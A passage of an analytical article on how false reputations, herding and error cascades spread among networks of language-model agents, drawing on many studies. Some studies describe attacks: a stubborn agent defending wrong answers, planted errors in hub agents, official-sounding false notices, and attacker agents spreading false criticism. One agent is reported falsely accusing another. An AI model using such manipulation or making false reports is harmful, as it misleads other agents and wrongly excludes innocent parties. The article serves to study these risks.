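This matters for wrongful exclusion because a well-informed latecomer is one of the few things that can end a wrong cascade. March and Ziegelmeyer traced the error partly to people reading too much into each guess and partly to people combining the evidence badly. So people tend to trust themselves too much when one or two others disagree with them, and too little when a crowd does.

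### Do language models herd?

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* adapted the urn experiment for nine language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The 2025 study gave each model one piece of private evidence and the choices of one to three advisers, and told it how accurate each source was. It then estimated how much weight the models gave to each source, where Bayes' rule requires a weight of 1.

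| Scenario | Accuracy of each source | Weight on own evidence | Weight on others' choices | Sided with own evidence at a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal case | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 40% |
| Medical diagnosis | 67% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 54% |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 61% |

When the evidence was fairly good, the models were cautious about everything and did not especially favour the crowd. When it was barely better than a coin toss, they gave others' choices almost twice the weight of their own evidence. This is worrying because weak evidence also makes wrong cascades most likely. But the scenario changed along with the accuracy of the evidence, so the models may simply defer more in legal cases. The advisers' choices were also fixed inputs, so the experiment measured how a model weighs a crowd and could not show a cascade developing.

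*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) let popular opinion form from the agents' own choices. It tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in a version of a well-known experiment on people's taste in music. Agents took turns looking at the titles of 48 new songs, picking four, reading their lyrics and deciding which to recommend. In one group of 1,440 agents per model, no agent saw other agents' recommendations. In 16 separate groups of 720, each agent saw how many recommendations every song had received so far, and in half of these groups the most popular songs were also listed first.

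Seeing the counts changed the results for every model. Hashemi and colleagues measured how far each group's recommendations departed from those of agents that chose independently, and compared this with data from the original human experiment. On average, the language models' recommendations departed about nine times as far as people's did when the songs were in random order, and four times as far when popular songs came first. The first 30 agents' choices usually predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to independent agents did.

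In 15 of the 16 human groups, later choices matched independent taste more closely than earlier ones had. The language models did not consistently correct themselves in this way, and when popular songs came first, the average change was close to zero. This suggests that an innocent agent might not recover from an unlucky start, although a longer experiment might have shown some correction.

Songs with few early recommendations attracted fewer readers, and agents could not recommend a song they had not read, so a song could fail without anyone condemning it. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four reduced this herding but did not remove it. A reliable agent could lose business in the same way, with no accusation to answer.

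The comparison with people is rough because the human participants listened to music and could decide how many songs to try, whereas the agents read lyrics. There was also no right answer, so a departure from independent taste is not necessarily a mistake. Comparisons between the models are more reliable. Models without a built-in reasoning mode departed two to three times as far from independent taste as reasoning models did, and models that scored higher on a general capability index tended to herd less. GPT-5 came close to the human level when popular songs came first, while the small Gemma 3 4B departed more than eight times as far as people did. Newer models may therefore herd less on simple choices like these, but Hashemi and colleagues warn that conversation, incentives and social pressure, all absent from their experiment, could increase herding.

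*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that larger models are worse at correcting errors when panels of agents assess applications in turn. With models of at least 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the agents agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected under 0.1% of errors, so later agents almost always repeated the first agent's decision. The paper attributes this to more capable models writing more authoritative reasons, which later agents find harder to reject.

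These two results can both be true. Parameter count is only a rough guide to capability, and the panel members read arguments, while the music agents saw only numbers. Similar models reading the same application might also agree without any copying, so the near-total agreement probably overstates the first agent's influence. The same paper also reports evidence that wording alone can influence later agents. When an agent described a risk as "slightly elevated but acceptable", denials by later agents rose by 23% compared with a neutral description of the same data. A mild reservation about a newcomer could lead later agents to refuse them in the same way.

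In the cascade model, agents go wrong because they cannot see the evidence. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* that agents can side with the majority even when they have better evidence available. In one test, a group of agents had to decide whether a news story was true. Seven agents found the story in popular outlets, while three slower ones traced it to a retracted scientific paper, according to a summary of the project, *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and Wang, 2025). The agent that gave the verdict received both sets of findings and sided with the seven every time. In repeated discussions, the majority prevailed even when the moderator had started out against it.

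A careful judge would have asked whether the seven had separate sources. The test was deliberately lopsided, so it is a poor guide to how often agents would fail in ordinary use. But it shows that making the evidence available is not always enough.

Rank had a similar effect in a medical test from the same project. One agent recommended the treatment in the guidelines, and another, instructed to act like a clinician with decades of experience, recommended a different one. The agents that reviewed and summarised the case chose the second agent's plan in all ten runs. Copying a better-informed agent is rational in the cascade model, but this agent's expertise was only a line in its prompt, and a malicious accuser could make the same claim about itself.

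## How does one report come to look like many?

Agent A hires a stranger, has a bad experience and tells agents B and C. All three then tell agent D, which has never dealt with the stranger. D has now heard three complaints about a single failed job.

In the running example, nine in ten agents are reliable and a bad report has a likelihood ratio of 6. If D knows that B and C are repeating A's story, it multiplies the 1 to 9 odds that the stranger is unreliable by 6 once, gets a probability of 0.40 and deals with the stranger. If D takes the complaints for three separate experiences, it multiplies by 6 three times, gets 0.96 and refuses. Nobody lied and D's arithmetic was correct, but D double counted because it was wrong about where the complaints came from. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, call this failure to allow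 for repetition "persuasion bias".

### Why D cannot tell copies from witnesses

B would send D the same message, that the stranger failed to deliver, whether B had hired the stranger or only heard about the failure from A. D cannot tell the two cases apart without provenance, a record of who first observed something and through whom the report passed.

D can still allow for copying. Suppose that, before reading the three messages, D thinks they are equally likely to come from one dealing or from three, and that agents pass on good and bad reports equally often. An unreliable stranger would then produce three complaints 60% of the time if there was one dealing and 21.6% of the time if there were three, which averages 40.8%. For a reliable stranger the figures are 10% and 0.1%, which average about 5%. The likelihood ratio is about 8, so D puts the probability that the stranger is unreliable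 at 0.47 and deals.

So three complaints give a listener with these doubts little more evidence than one. A reliable agent hardly ever disappoints three partners in a row, so if the stranger is reliable, the complaints are almost certainly copies. D should refuse only if it initially puts the chance of copying below about 41%.

But D would also reach 0.47 if the stranger really had let down three partners, and would then deal with a stranger that is almost certainly unreliable. Agents that suspect copying wrongly exclude fewer strangers but wrongly include more, much as they would with a higher threshold.

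### Copies of copies

The error grows when agents form their opinions one after another. Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, model people who understand that earlier movers acted on evidence but forget that those movers also learned from the ones before them. In the running example, each agent announces how likely it thinks the stranger is to be unreliable, and only the first agent has dealt with the stranger.

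| Agent | Own experience | Times it counts the one bad dealing | Probability it announces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one bad dealing | 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | none | 1 | 0.40 |
| 3 | none | 2 | 0.80 |
| 4 | none | 4 | 0.99 |

Agent 3 hears 0.40 twice, counts this as two separate bad dealings, and moves to 0.80. Agent 4 counts those two and takes agent 3's 0.80 as two more, making four. The count doubles with each agent, while a good dealing only divides the odds that the stranger is unreliable by 2.25. A fifth agent that had a good dealing with the stranger would therefore still be more than 99% sure that the stranger was unreliable. Agents that allowed for the copying would all have stayed at 0.40.

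This differs from an information cascade, in which agents know that the later choices add no information. Eyster and Rabin point out that rational agents cannot often be both confident and wrong. If there is a 40% chance that they settle on the wrong answer, their average confidence can be at most 60%. This limit does not apply to naive followers, who became fully confident of the wrong answer 11% of the time in the paper's main simulations, where rational agents would always have learned the truth. Naive followers can even do worse, on average, than if they had seen nobody else's choices.

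Naive followers are also much harder to correct. In the earlier cascade example, a careful onlooker who had seen ten refusals would put the odds of unreliability at about 3 to 1, so one weak public test could reopen the question. An onlooker who takes each refusal for a separate failed trial would put them at nearly 4,800 to 1, and the same test would lower them only to about 3,200 to 1.

Eyster and Rabin describe their model as a simplification that leaves out other common mistakes, and people in the laboratory often give too little weight to others' choices. But the model fits March and Ziegelmeyer's finding that even well-informed participants gave in to large majorities.

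### Averaging opinions

Agents may also combine opinions without counting reports at all. In the model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, every agent repeatedly replaces its opinion with a weighted average of its own and others' opinions:

$$x(t+1)=W\,x(t)$$

Here *x*(*t*) is the list of opinions in round *t*, and each row of the table *W* shows how one agent divides its attention. The numbers in each row add up to 1.

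Suppose A, B and C have each dealt twice with the same agent. Both of A's dealings went badly, so A puts the probability of unreliability at 0.80. B and C had only good dealings and put it at 0.02. A pays little attention to the others, while B and C each divide their attention equally between themselves and A:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.1&0.1\\0.5&0.5&0\\0.5&0&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

In the first round, B's new opinion is half of 0.80 plus half of 0.02, or 0.41. The rest follows in the same way.

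| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Eventually | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

By the second round, B and C refuse to deal with a partner that has never let them down. If the three had pooled their six dealings, four good and two bad, Bayes' rule would have given 0.14. Double counting is part of the reason. B has heard all of A's evidence after one round, but in the next round it weights A's opinion as if A had learned something new.

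The final consensus is a weighted average of the starting opinions, and the network alone determines the weights. An agent's weight, or influence, is the sum of the attention it receives, with attention from influential agents counting for more. For A this means

$$s_A=0.8\,s_A+0.5\,s_B+0.5\,s_C$$

The three weights add up to 1, so A has a weight of 5/7 and the others have 1/7 each. A counts five times as much as B, even though all three agents had equally good evidence. DeMarzo and colleagues likewise conclude that, under persuasion bias, influence generally depends on how well connected someone is as well as how accurate they are.

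Averaging is safer than counting in one way, because no opinion can become more extreme than the most extreme one at the start. If A had had only one bad dealing and started at 0.40, nobody would have passed 0.50. A network that averages can therefore exclude an agent only if at least one member was already convinced. With counting, D was ready to exclude after hearing from three agents that should each have been at 0.40.

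### When a large network still reaches the truth

Repeated averaging can also lead a network to the truth. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, consider agents whose starting opinions equal the truth plus independent random errors with mean zero. They prove that as such a network grows, its consensus approaches the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero.

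If all links are mutual and agents divide their attention equally, an agent's influence is its share of all the links. On a ring of 1,000 agents, each listening to itself and its two neighbours, every agent has a thousandth of the influence and individual errors cancel out. In a star of the same size, 999 agents listen only to themselves and to one hub. The hub has about a third of the influence, and would still have about a third if the network had a million members. If the hub wrongly judges an innocent agent, it therefore does lasting damage to that agent's reputation, however many others have dealt with the agent. A widely read forum account could be such a hub.

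Golub and Jackson show that a small group, like a single agent, prevents a network from learning the truth if everyone pays the group some attention, even indirectly, and the group's share of attention does not shrink as the network grows. They also find that how quickly agents agree is unrelated to whether they are right, so rapid agreement about an accused agent is not evidence of accuracy.

Their result also requires every agent to start with some evidence, but most members of a network will never have met a given stranger. In *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents*, Banerjee, Breza and colleagues (2019) studied networks where agents with no opinion adopt one from the agents they hear from. Each original piece of evidence then counts roughly in proportion to the number of agents that are closer to its source than to any other source, with well-connected agents counting for more. The consensus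 may reflect only a fraction of the evidence, even in networks that would have reached the truth if everyone had started with some evidence. A false accusation that starts near the centre can therefore outweigh several accurate reports from the edge.

### What one agent that never updates does to the rest

In the three-agent example, A moved from 0.80 to 0.58. If A had stayed at 0.80 while B and C went on averaging, their opinions would have risen from 0.02 to 0.41, 0.61 and 0.70, and eventually to 0.80. Giving A less weight only delays this. If B gave A's opinion a weight of 0.01 and its own a weight of 0.99, B would pass 0.50 after 95 rounds instead of two, but would still end at 0.80.

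*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) applies this result to AI agents. If one agent never changes its opinion, every agent connected to it eventually adopts that opinion, provided the others are all willing to give up their starting opinions. The stubborn agent doesn't need to be competent or have a good reputation. When the research centre CISPA announced the work in September 2026, Abedini compared the problem to a neighbour who keeps telling others that you make noise at night (idw, *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem*, 2026).

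Agents can resist by giving some permanent weight to what they first believed. The Friedkin–Johnsen model, which the paper borrows from sociology, adds this to DeGroot's rule:

$$x_i(t+1)=\gamma_i\,x_i(0)+(1-\gamma_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t)$$

The number γ (gamma) is the weight that agent *i* always gives to its starting opinion. If B sets it at 0.5 and otherwise behaves as before, B's opinion settles at 0.28 and B keeps dealing with the accused agent, even though A never changes its opinion. But if A were right, perhaps because it had inspected the accused agent's work closely, B would still stop at 0.28 and keep dealing with an unreliable partner. Abedini and colleagues also warn that stubborn agents find it harder to agree, and that a stubborn agent that is honest but less competent can distort the result.

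Their experiments used six language models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, in small groups that discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds. One agent, the attacker, had instructions to defend a wrong answer throughout. The researchers measured how often the other agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one on questions they had all answered correctly without an attacker. In groups of six, the agents switched 65% of the time when the attacker was the hub of a star network, 33% when everyone could talk to everyone, and 24% when the attacker was at the edge of a star.

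The Friedkin–Johnsen model accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation in the agents' stated probabilities, depending on the language model and the task. When fitted to the earlier rounds, it also predicted the last three well. Abedini and colleagues cite other research in which plain DeGroot averaging described AI agents poorly. That fits these results, because under plain averaging a persistent attacker would eventually have won every time. The agents in these tests evidently kept some attachment to their first answers. However, the questions were about general knowledge and the choice of software tools, and agents may hold opinions about a stranger less firmly.

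Adding members reduces an attacker's influence only in some networks. If everyone can talk to everyone and agents divide their attention equally, the attacker's share of the final opinion shrinks towards zero as the group grows. A hub's share does not, in line with Golub and Jackson's result, and neither does the share of an attacker that keeps a fixed fraction of everyone's attention, for example by posting more than anyone else.

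### Errors that spread through teams of AI agents

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested teams of three or four agents built with six common software frameworks. They gave the first agent to act instructions containing an error, a plausible but outdated notice about where to find some data. In five frameworks every agent eventually adopted the error, and in the sixth 89% did. Several teams included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the spread. In two frameworks organised around a central agent, an error planted in that agent reached the whole team, while one planted in an ordinary worker reached only 10% to 16%.

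The paper's mathematical model treats every message containing the error as a separate chance to persuade the reader:

$$P(\text{adopt})=1-(1-\beta)^n$$

This is the simplest case, where *n* neighbours already repeat the error and each persuades the reader with probability β (beta). In a network of five agents that could all read each other, the best fit for β was 0.37. One neighbour would then persuade the reader 37% of the time and three would do so 75% of the time, even if all three got the error from the same source. The close fit suggests that agents respond to repetition much as D did. But Xie and colleagues used a meaningless code word for this measurement, and an agent can repeat such a word without believing anything, so the fit is only weak evidence of double counting.

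The near-total spread also depended on where the error started and how it was worded. False claims that the researchers inserted as ordinary, plainly worded messages rarely affected the team's final work, but claims worded to sound official or urgent usually did. An accusation that looks like a platform's security notice may therefore spread much further than the same accusation from an unknown agent. This is an inference from errors about tasks, since the study did not test judgments about agents.

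*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) studies teams in which no agent intends to deceive. Three agents answered a question after one, two or all of them had read the same false passage. They either debated before deciding or answered separately and went with the majority. Comparing the two conditions shows how much of a debate's success comes from discussion and how much from outvoting the misinformed agent.

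With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the separate vote. On questions of moral judgment it was worse for all three models tested, by 7 to 12 percentage points when the debate ended in a vote. The agent that believed the false passage sometimes persuaded the others, who would have outvoted it in a separate vote.

When two agents had read the passage, the separate vote counted one false source twice. With two or three misinformed agents, debate raised accuracy by up to 24 points over the separate vote, though one of the three models gained on only some tasks. So agents that discuss their reasons can correct some double counting, but when most of them are well informed, discussion may spread an error that a vote would have contained.

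Becker and colleagues also found that informed agents who disagreed with the misinformed agent were no more likely to adopt its answer than any other dissenter's. The misinformed agent had more effect because it disagreed more often and because it sometimes spoke last. Others adopted its answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, compared with at most 17% when it spoke first. An accuser that comments repeatedly and has the last word might gain the same advantage without better evidence. The study deliberately used the most misleading passages, so milder errors would probably spread less.

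Of these studies of AI agents, only *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) concerns reputation directly. Wu and Silva trained simple programs that learn from rewards, not language models. Each program formed opinions of the others from what it saw, averaged them with its neighbours' opinions by DeGroot's rule, and began the next step with the result. A program's own reputation was part of its reward. In one game, ten programs gathered apples that grew back only if some remained, and could temporarily remove one another from play. With reputations, average harvests rose from roughly 50 apples to more than 110.

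The study measures cooperation and its benefits, but not how many agents were wrongly judged. Its "punishment accuracy" is the share of removals that hit a program with a negative reputation, so removing an innocent program with such a reputation counts as accurate. This probably happened, because under the study's rules a program that sees no apples nearby lowers its opinion of every other program in view, whichever one ate them. When opinions reached the whole population, harvests were highest but least equally shared. Wu and Silva suggest that programs with poor reputations may have been removed repeatedly and had little chance to recover. Comparing each removal with what the target had done would show how many of those programs deserved removal. The study also assumes that all gossip is truthful.

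### Agents built on the same model

Agents can make the same mistake without communicating. Suppose three agents built on the same language model each read the log of a failed job and blame the same innocent partner. None has copied another, and a record of provenance would correctly list three separate first-hand judgments. But if all three misread the log for the same reason, the second and third judgments add no evidence against the partner.

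D's earlier calculation applies here too. The three share a model, so there may be a 50% chance that they would give the same verdict whatever the truth. If so, and if they otherwise judge independently, the probability that the accused is unreliable is 0.47, not 0.96.

Adding more such agents helps surprisingly little. If their errors have the same size and each pair has a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* opinions is only as accurate as that of

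$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent agents. With a correlation of 0.5, ten agents are worth 1.8 independent ones and a thousand are worth just under two. Golub and Jackson's result no longer protects the accused, because it assumed independent errors. Changing whom agents listen to would not restore it. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) describes a group's final belief as a weighted average of its members' initial beliefs, and if every member starts with the same error, every weighted average contains it.

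The evidence for shared errors in current models is indirect. Becker and colleagues found that, without any misinformation, a majority vote of three answers from the same model changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points compared with a single answer. If errors were independent and each answer had an 80% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. The small change suggests that a model tends to miss the same questions each time. But these were repeated answers to the same prompt, and agents with different instructions, tools and memories should differ more.

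Using models from different companies may help only partly. Becker and colleagues had three models from different developers each write false passages, and every model's passages lowered the accuracy of all three. On moral questions, passages written by GLM-4.7 lowered its own accuracy by 54 percentage points, GPT-OSS's by 46 and Llama 3.3's by about 36. The models therefore share a weakness, but these results don't show that they failed on the same questions.

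A shared error can also put most agents on the wrong side from the start. Dolan (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* that AI agents can reach a consensus by adopting the most popular opinion, and that two follow-up studies suggest they do so even when it is wrong. If most agents in a network misread the same log, the few that read it correctly may therefore adopt the wrong reading. The same process can protect a guilty agent, because agents built on the same model are likely to miss the same faults.

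## Does gossip help agents cooperate, and what do mistakes do to it?

Gossip can spread an error, but without it a cheat can keep finding new victims. In what economists and biologists call the donation game, an agent can give up, say, 1 unit to give a stranger 5. If everyone helps, everyone gains. But two agents that will never meet again cannot return the help or punish a refusal, so a self-interested agent does best to refuse.

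One way for agents to sustain cooperation is indirect reciprocity, in which they help those they know to have helped others. An agent that gives up 1 unit to help another keeps a good reputation, which can later bring it 5 units, provided that others hear about its behaviour and refuse to help agents with bad reputations.

### Gossip and exclusion among people

Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014), in *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups*, tested whether gossip and exclusion help people cooperate, using 216 participants. Players decided how much money to put into a fund that benefited their whole group, so a player who gave nothing still gained from what the others gave. The groups changed between rounds. In some conditions, players could send a note about a group member to that person's next group, and in one of these the next group could also exclude someone.

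Players readily passed on information about one another. The recipients used it to exclude people who had behaved selfishly, and the remaining members could then contribute with less fear of exploitation. Players who returned after being excluded contributed about as much as those who had never been excluded.

That last result is a good argument for exclusion, because it suggests that a temporary refusal can change someone's behavior as well as protect others. But the argument applies only if the excluded person has a fault and can correct it. A generous player excluded because of a false note would have nothing to correct, and an incompetent AI agent may be unable to improve.

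### Gossip among language-model agents

In the main experiment of *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, nine language-model agents played the donation game for 36 rounds, one for each possible pair. The agents had instructions to maximise their own long-term payoff. In a system called ALIGN, each recipient published a message about the donor for every agent to read. Without these messages, six of the eight models tested never helped, and GPT-4o mini, which helped most often, did so 36% of the time. With the messages, the rate of helping ranged from 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100% for DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode.

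Gossip worked only if the agents expected to need their reputations later. When the reasoning models knew which round would be the last, they almost never helped, even with gossip. Game theory predicts this, because nobody has a reason to help in the last round, so nobody has a reason to earn a good reputation in the round before it, and the same argument applies to every earlier round.

The study also proves that gossip can sustain cooperation when the game has no known end. The proof uses a harsh rule, under which agents help anyone whom nobody has reported for refusing, and never again help anyone whom somebody has. Let *c* be the cost of helping, *b* the benefit to the recipient, and γ the value an agent places on a unit in the next round compared with a unit now. An agent alternates between giving and receiving, so continued cooperation is worth

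$$-c+\gamma b-\gamma^2c+\dots=\frac{\gamma b-c}{1-\gamma^2}$$

An agent with one bad report gets nothing from then on, so an agent is better off helping as long as γ is at least *c*/*b*. In the experiment, *c* was 1, *b* was 5 and γ was 0.99, so cooperation was worth about 198 units. An innocent agent would lose all of this after a single false report.

The proof shows that permanent exclusion is sufficient for cooperation, but with these payoffs a much shorter exclusion would also be enough. Refusing to help saves 1 unit, while missing one later donation means losing 4.95. Even if only one refusal in four led to a report, the expected loss would be about 1.24, still more than the saving.

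The agents in the experiment were free to follow a milder rule, and some of their reports were false. One agent, running on Qwen3-235B, received help from an agent called Jack, then announced that Jack had refused and advised everyone not to help him. The experiment also included two planted attackers that never helped, praised each other and falsely criticised the rest. With most models, the honest agents still earned more on average than the attackers. However, the honest agents' average can be higher even if one of them receives no donations, and it does not show how many innocent agents were refused help. Each agent also had only four turns as a donor, which left little time for the harm from a false accusation to build up.

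Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of gossip from that of first-hand evidence in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems). They built RepuNet, in which agents record opinions of their partners, gossip about them and decide whom to keep dealing with. Twenty agents running on GPT-4o mini, half of them instructed to be selfish and half cooperative, took part in three scenarios: a Prisoner's Dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme and an investment game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, it earns nothing and the other earns 5.

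| Share of agents cooperating at the end | Full system | No gossip | No recorded reputations | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 93% | 90% | 46% | 9% |
| Energy saving | 85% | 81% | 29% | 19% |
| Investment | 98% | 96% | 26% | 17% |

Gossip raised cooperation by only two to four percentage points when agents remembered their own dealings. Its effect was much larger in ALIGN, probably because no two agents met twice, so remembering a past partner didn't help. Gossip therefore seems to help most among strangers, who are also the least able to check whether it is true.

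As a defence against false gossip, each listener in RepuNet rates how credible a story is, partly by the reputation of the agent telling it. But the experiments planted no false stories to test this defence, and about 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving scenario was praise, so there were few accusations there. Ren and colleagues found that agents with better reputations cooperated more and that badly regarded agents became isolated, but they did not count how many of the isolated agents deserved to be isolated.

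### Four rules for judging a refusal

Mistakes are easier to trace in mathematical models, where every agent considers every other agent either good or bad. An agent helps those it considers good and refuses the rest. Observers then use a rule, called a norm, to update their opinion of the donor, the agent that had the chance to help.

Under all four of the best-known norms, an observer judges it good to help a recipient they consider good, and bad to refuse. The norms differ on how to judge helping or refusing a recipient the observer considers bad.

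| Norm | Donor helps a bad recipient | Donor refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | good |
| Stern judging | bad | good |
| Shunning | bad | bad |

Image scoring is simple because it is based only on whether the donor helped, but an agent that refuses to help a cheat gets a bad reputation for it. Others then refuse that agent and get bad reputations too. *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity* (Uchida and Sasaki, 2013) describes how bad reputations can spread this way until nobody has a good one. Shunning has the same problem and also gives a bad reputation to anyone who helps an agent with a bad reputation.

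Simple standing and stern judging avoid the problem by counting justified refusals as good. Both belong to the "leading eight", the norms that Ohtsuki and Iwasa identified as able to sustain cooperation when everyone shares the same opinion of each agent. If the only errors are that donors fail to give intended help with probability ε, the share of agents with a good reputation under stern judging settles at 1/(1 + ε), or about 95% when ε is 0.05. An agent that fails to help by mistake loses its good reputation but regains it with its next correct act.

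### How one mistaken opinion spreads

Under private assessment, each agent keeps its own opinion of every other agent, so opinions can differ. Suppose a network uses stern judging and everyone thinks well of C except X, which has misread a log and thinks C is bad. A helps C. The others approve, but X believes A has helped a bad agent, so it now thinks A is bad. B then helps A, and X decides B is bad too.

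Next, X refuses to help A. Everyone else who sees the refusal thinks A is good, so they conclude X is bad. Y misses the refusal, still thinks X is good, and helps X. Agents that saw the refusal now think Y is bad, while those that missed it think Y is good. The original mistake concerned only C, but the network is now divided over Y, and neither side has broken the norm.

The other norms would have led to different results. The next table shows what happens to A's reputation if observers disagree about C.

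| Norm | A helps C | A refuses C |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | all think A good | all think A bad |
| Simple standing | all think A good | opinions of A split |
| Stern judging | opinions of A split | opinions of A split |
| Shunning | opinions of A split | all think A bad |

Under stern judging, observers who disagree about C will also disagree about A, whether A helps C or refuses. Under simple standing, they agree that A is good if A helps, so the disagreement spreads only if A refuses. Under shunning, it spreads only if A helps. If A refuses, the observers agree that A is bad, even if A was acting on an honest opinion of C.

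### Where the disagreement ends

A short calculation shows how far disagreement spreads under stern judging. Take two observers who see every act. Let *d* be the share of agents about whom they disagree, and *m* the chance that exactly one of them misjudges a given act. If they disagree about the recipient, they will disagree about the donor unless exactly one of them makes a mistake. If they agree about the recipient, they will disagree about the donor only if exactly one does. In the long run, therefore,

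$$d=d(1-m)+(1-d)m$$

For any *m* above zero, the solution is *d* = 1/2, so the two observers eventually agree only half the time, as they would by chance. Rarer mistakes only delay this. Uchida and Sasaki proved that each agent eventually thinks well of only half the others, and that the same happens when agents miss some of the acts. In one simulation with 100 agents, 99% of them observed each act and only 1% of judgments were wrong. All the agents began with good reputations and still mostly agreed after 50 acts, but after 5,000 acts their opinions were completely disordered.

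All the agents in this model follow the same cooperative rule, so nobody deserves a bad reputation, yet half the network refuses to help any given agent. Wrongful inclusion also rises. Half the observers approve of an agent that never helps anyone, because they think badly of whomever it refuses, so reputations no longer separate helpers from cheats.

In *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022) derived formulas for how reputations settle under all four norms. The results below apply these formulas to a case where donors do the opposite of what they intended 10% of the time and each observer misjudges 10% of acts.

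| Norm | Average approval | How approval is distributed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple standing | 77% | 71% of agents have the approval of 90% of the network; 13% have the approval of only 18% |
| Stern judging | 50% | every agent has the approval of about half the network |
| Image scoring | 50% | half the agents have the approval of 90% of the network, half of only 10% |
| Shunning | 12% | 80% of agents have the approval of only 10% of the network |

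Image scoring does better here than in Uchida and Sasaki's account because errors can create good reputations as well as bad ones. Some donors help by accident, and some observers mistake a refusal for help.

Simple standing has the highest average approval, but it also concentrates harm the most on a minority. The 13% of agents with very low approval have just refused to help someone nearly everyone likes. Half of these refusals are slips and half come from donors that thought the recipient was bad, but almost every observer condemns the donor in either case. If both error rates fall to 1%, fewer agents are wrongly condemned (about 2% at any time), but observers are more united against them, with about 98% of the network thinking badly of them.

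Under simple standing, a condemned agent regains its good reputation as soon as it helps anyone. In the model, every agent eventually gets that chance because donors are picked at random, regardless of reputation. In a real network, an agent with a bad reputation may be given no work, and so have no chance to recover.

### Which norms survive

These results describe populations in which everyone follows the same strategy. In *Indirect Reciprocity with Private, Noisy, and Incomplete Information*, Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) tested whether the leading eight norms sustain cooperation under private assessment when agents can switch to more successful strategies. Most of the norms were no longer stable once agents sometimes misperceived what others did. Even when one took hold, frequent errors could greatly reduce cooperation.

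When agents disagree about reputations, the norms that otherwise work best can become the worst. In *Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation in Indirect Reciprocity under Noisy and Private Assessment* (2023), Fujimoto and Ohtsuki proved that simple standing can keep cooperation stable under private assessment, while stern judging never can. Each act of help repairs disagreements under simple standing, but they accumulate under stern judging.

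Language models differ in the norms they use. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of a donor helping or refusing to help a recipient. Each description stated what the model already thought of the recipient, and the model had to call the donor good or bad. Nearly all the models approved of helping good people and disapproved of refusing to help them. Most also approved of helping bad people, but they disagreed about refusing to help them. Smaller and older models tended towards image scoring, while newer and larger ones tended towards simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B was close to stern judging.

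Pires and colleagues then simulated a population that adopted each model's judgments. With public reputations, stern judging produced cooperation in about 96% of dealings, simple standing in 75%, image scoring in 51% and shunning in 24%. Llama 3.3 70B's norm produced the most cooperation of the models compared when reputations were public, but almost none when they were private. Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm, which was close to image scoring, produced only moderate cooperation with public reputations but lost little of it when they became private.

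In these simulations, only norms near image scoring kept a moderate level of cooperation under private assessment. This can be consistent with the proof that simple standing can be stable, despite the apparent conflict, because a norm can be stable once established but still be established only a small part of the time. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki asked whether a population that already cooperates can resist newcomers with other strategies. Pires and colleagues measured average cooperation while agents kept switching between always helping, never helping and helping only those with good reputations.

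The simulations assume that all agents use one model's norm. Agents running on different models could reach opposite verdicts on the same justified refusal, even if none of them misread it. A single model can also be inconsistent. Nearly all the models tested changed some verdicts with the gender or apparent cultural background of the names, and more often with the situation described. Newer models may judge differently, but anyone running a network would still need to check that its agents share a norm.

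Instructions can change these norms. When Pires and colleagues told four of the models that their verdicts might influence others and that the goal was to maximise cooperation, all four moved towards image scoring. Image scoring is a sensible choice if reputations are private but a poor one if they are public. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* gives another reason to agree in advance on what a judgment means. When recipients could publish only a 0 or a 1, agents running on o4-mini helped 20% of the time if the numbers had no agreed meaning, and 99% of the time if they all knew that 1 meant approval.

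### Gossip restores agreement, but not accuracy

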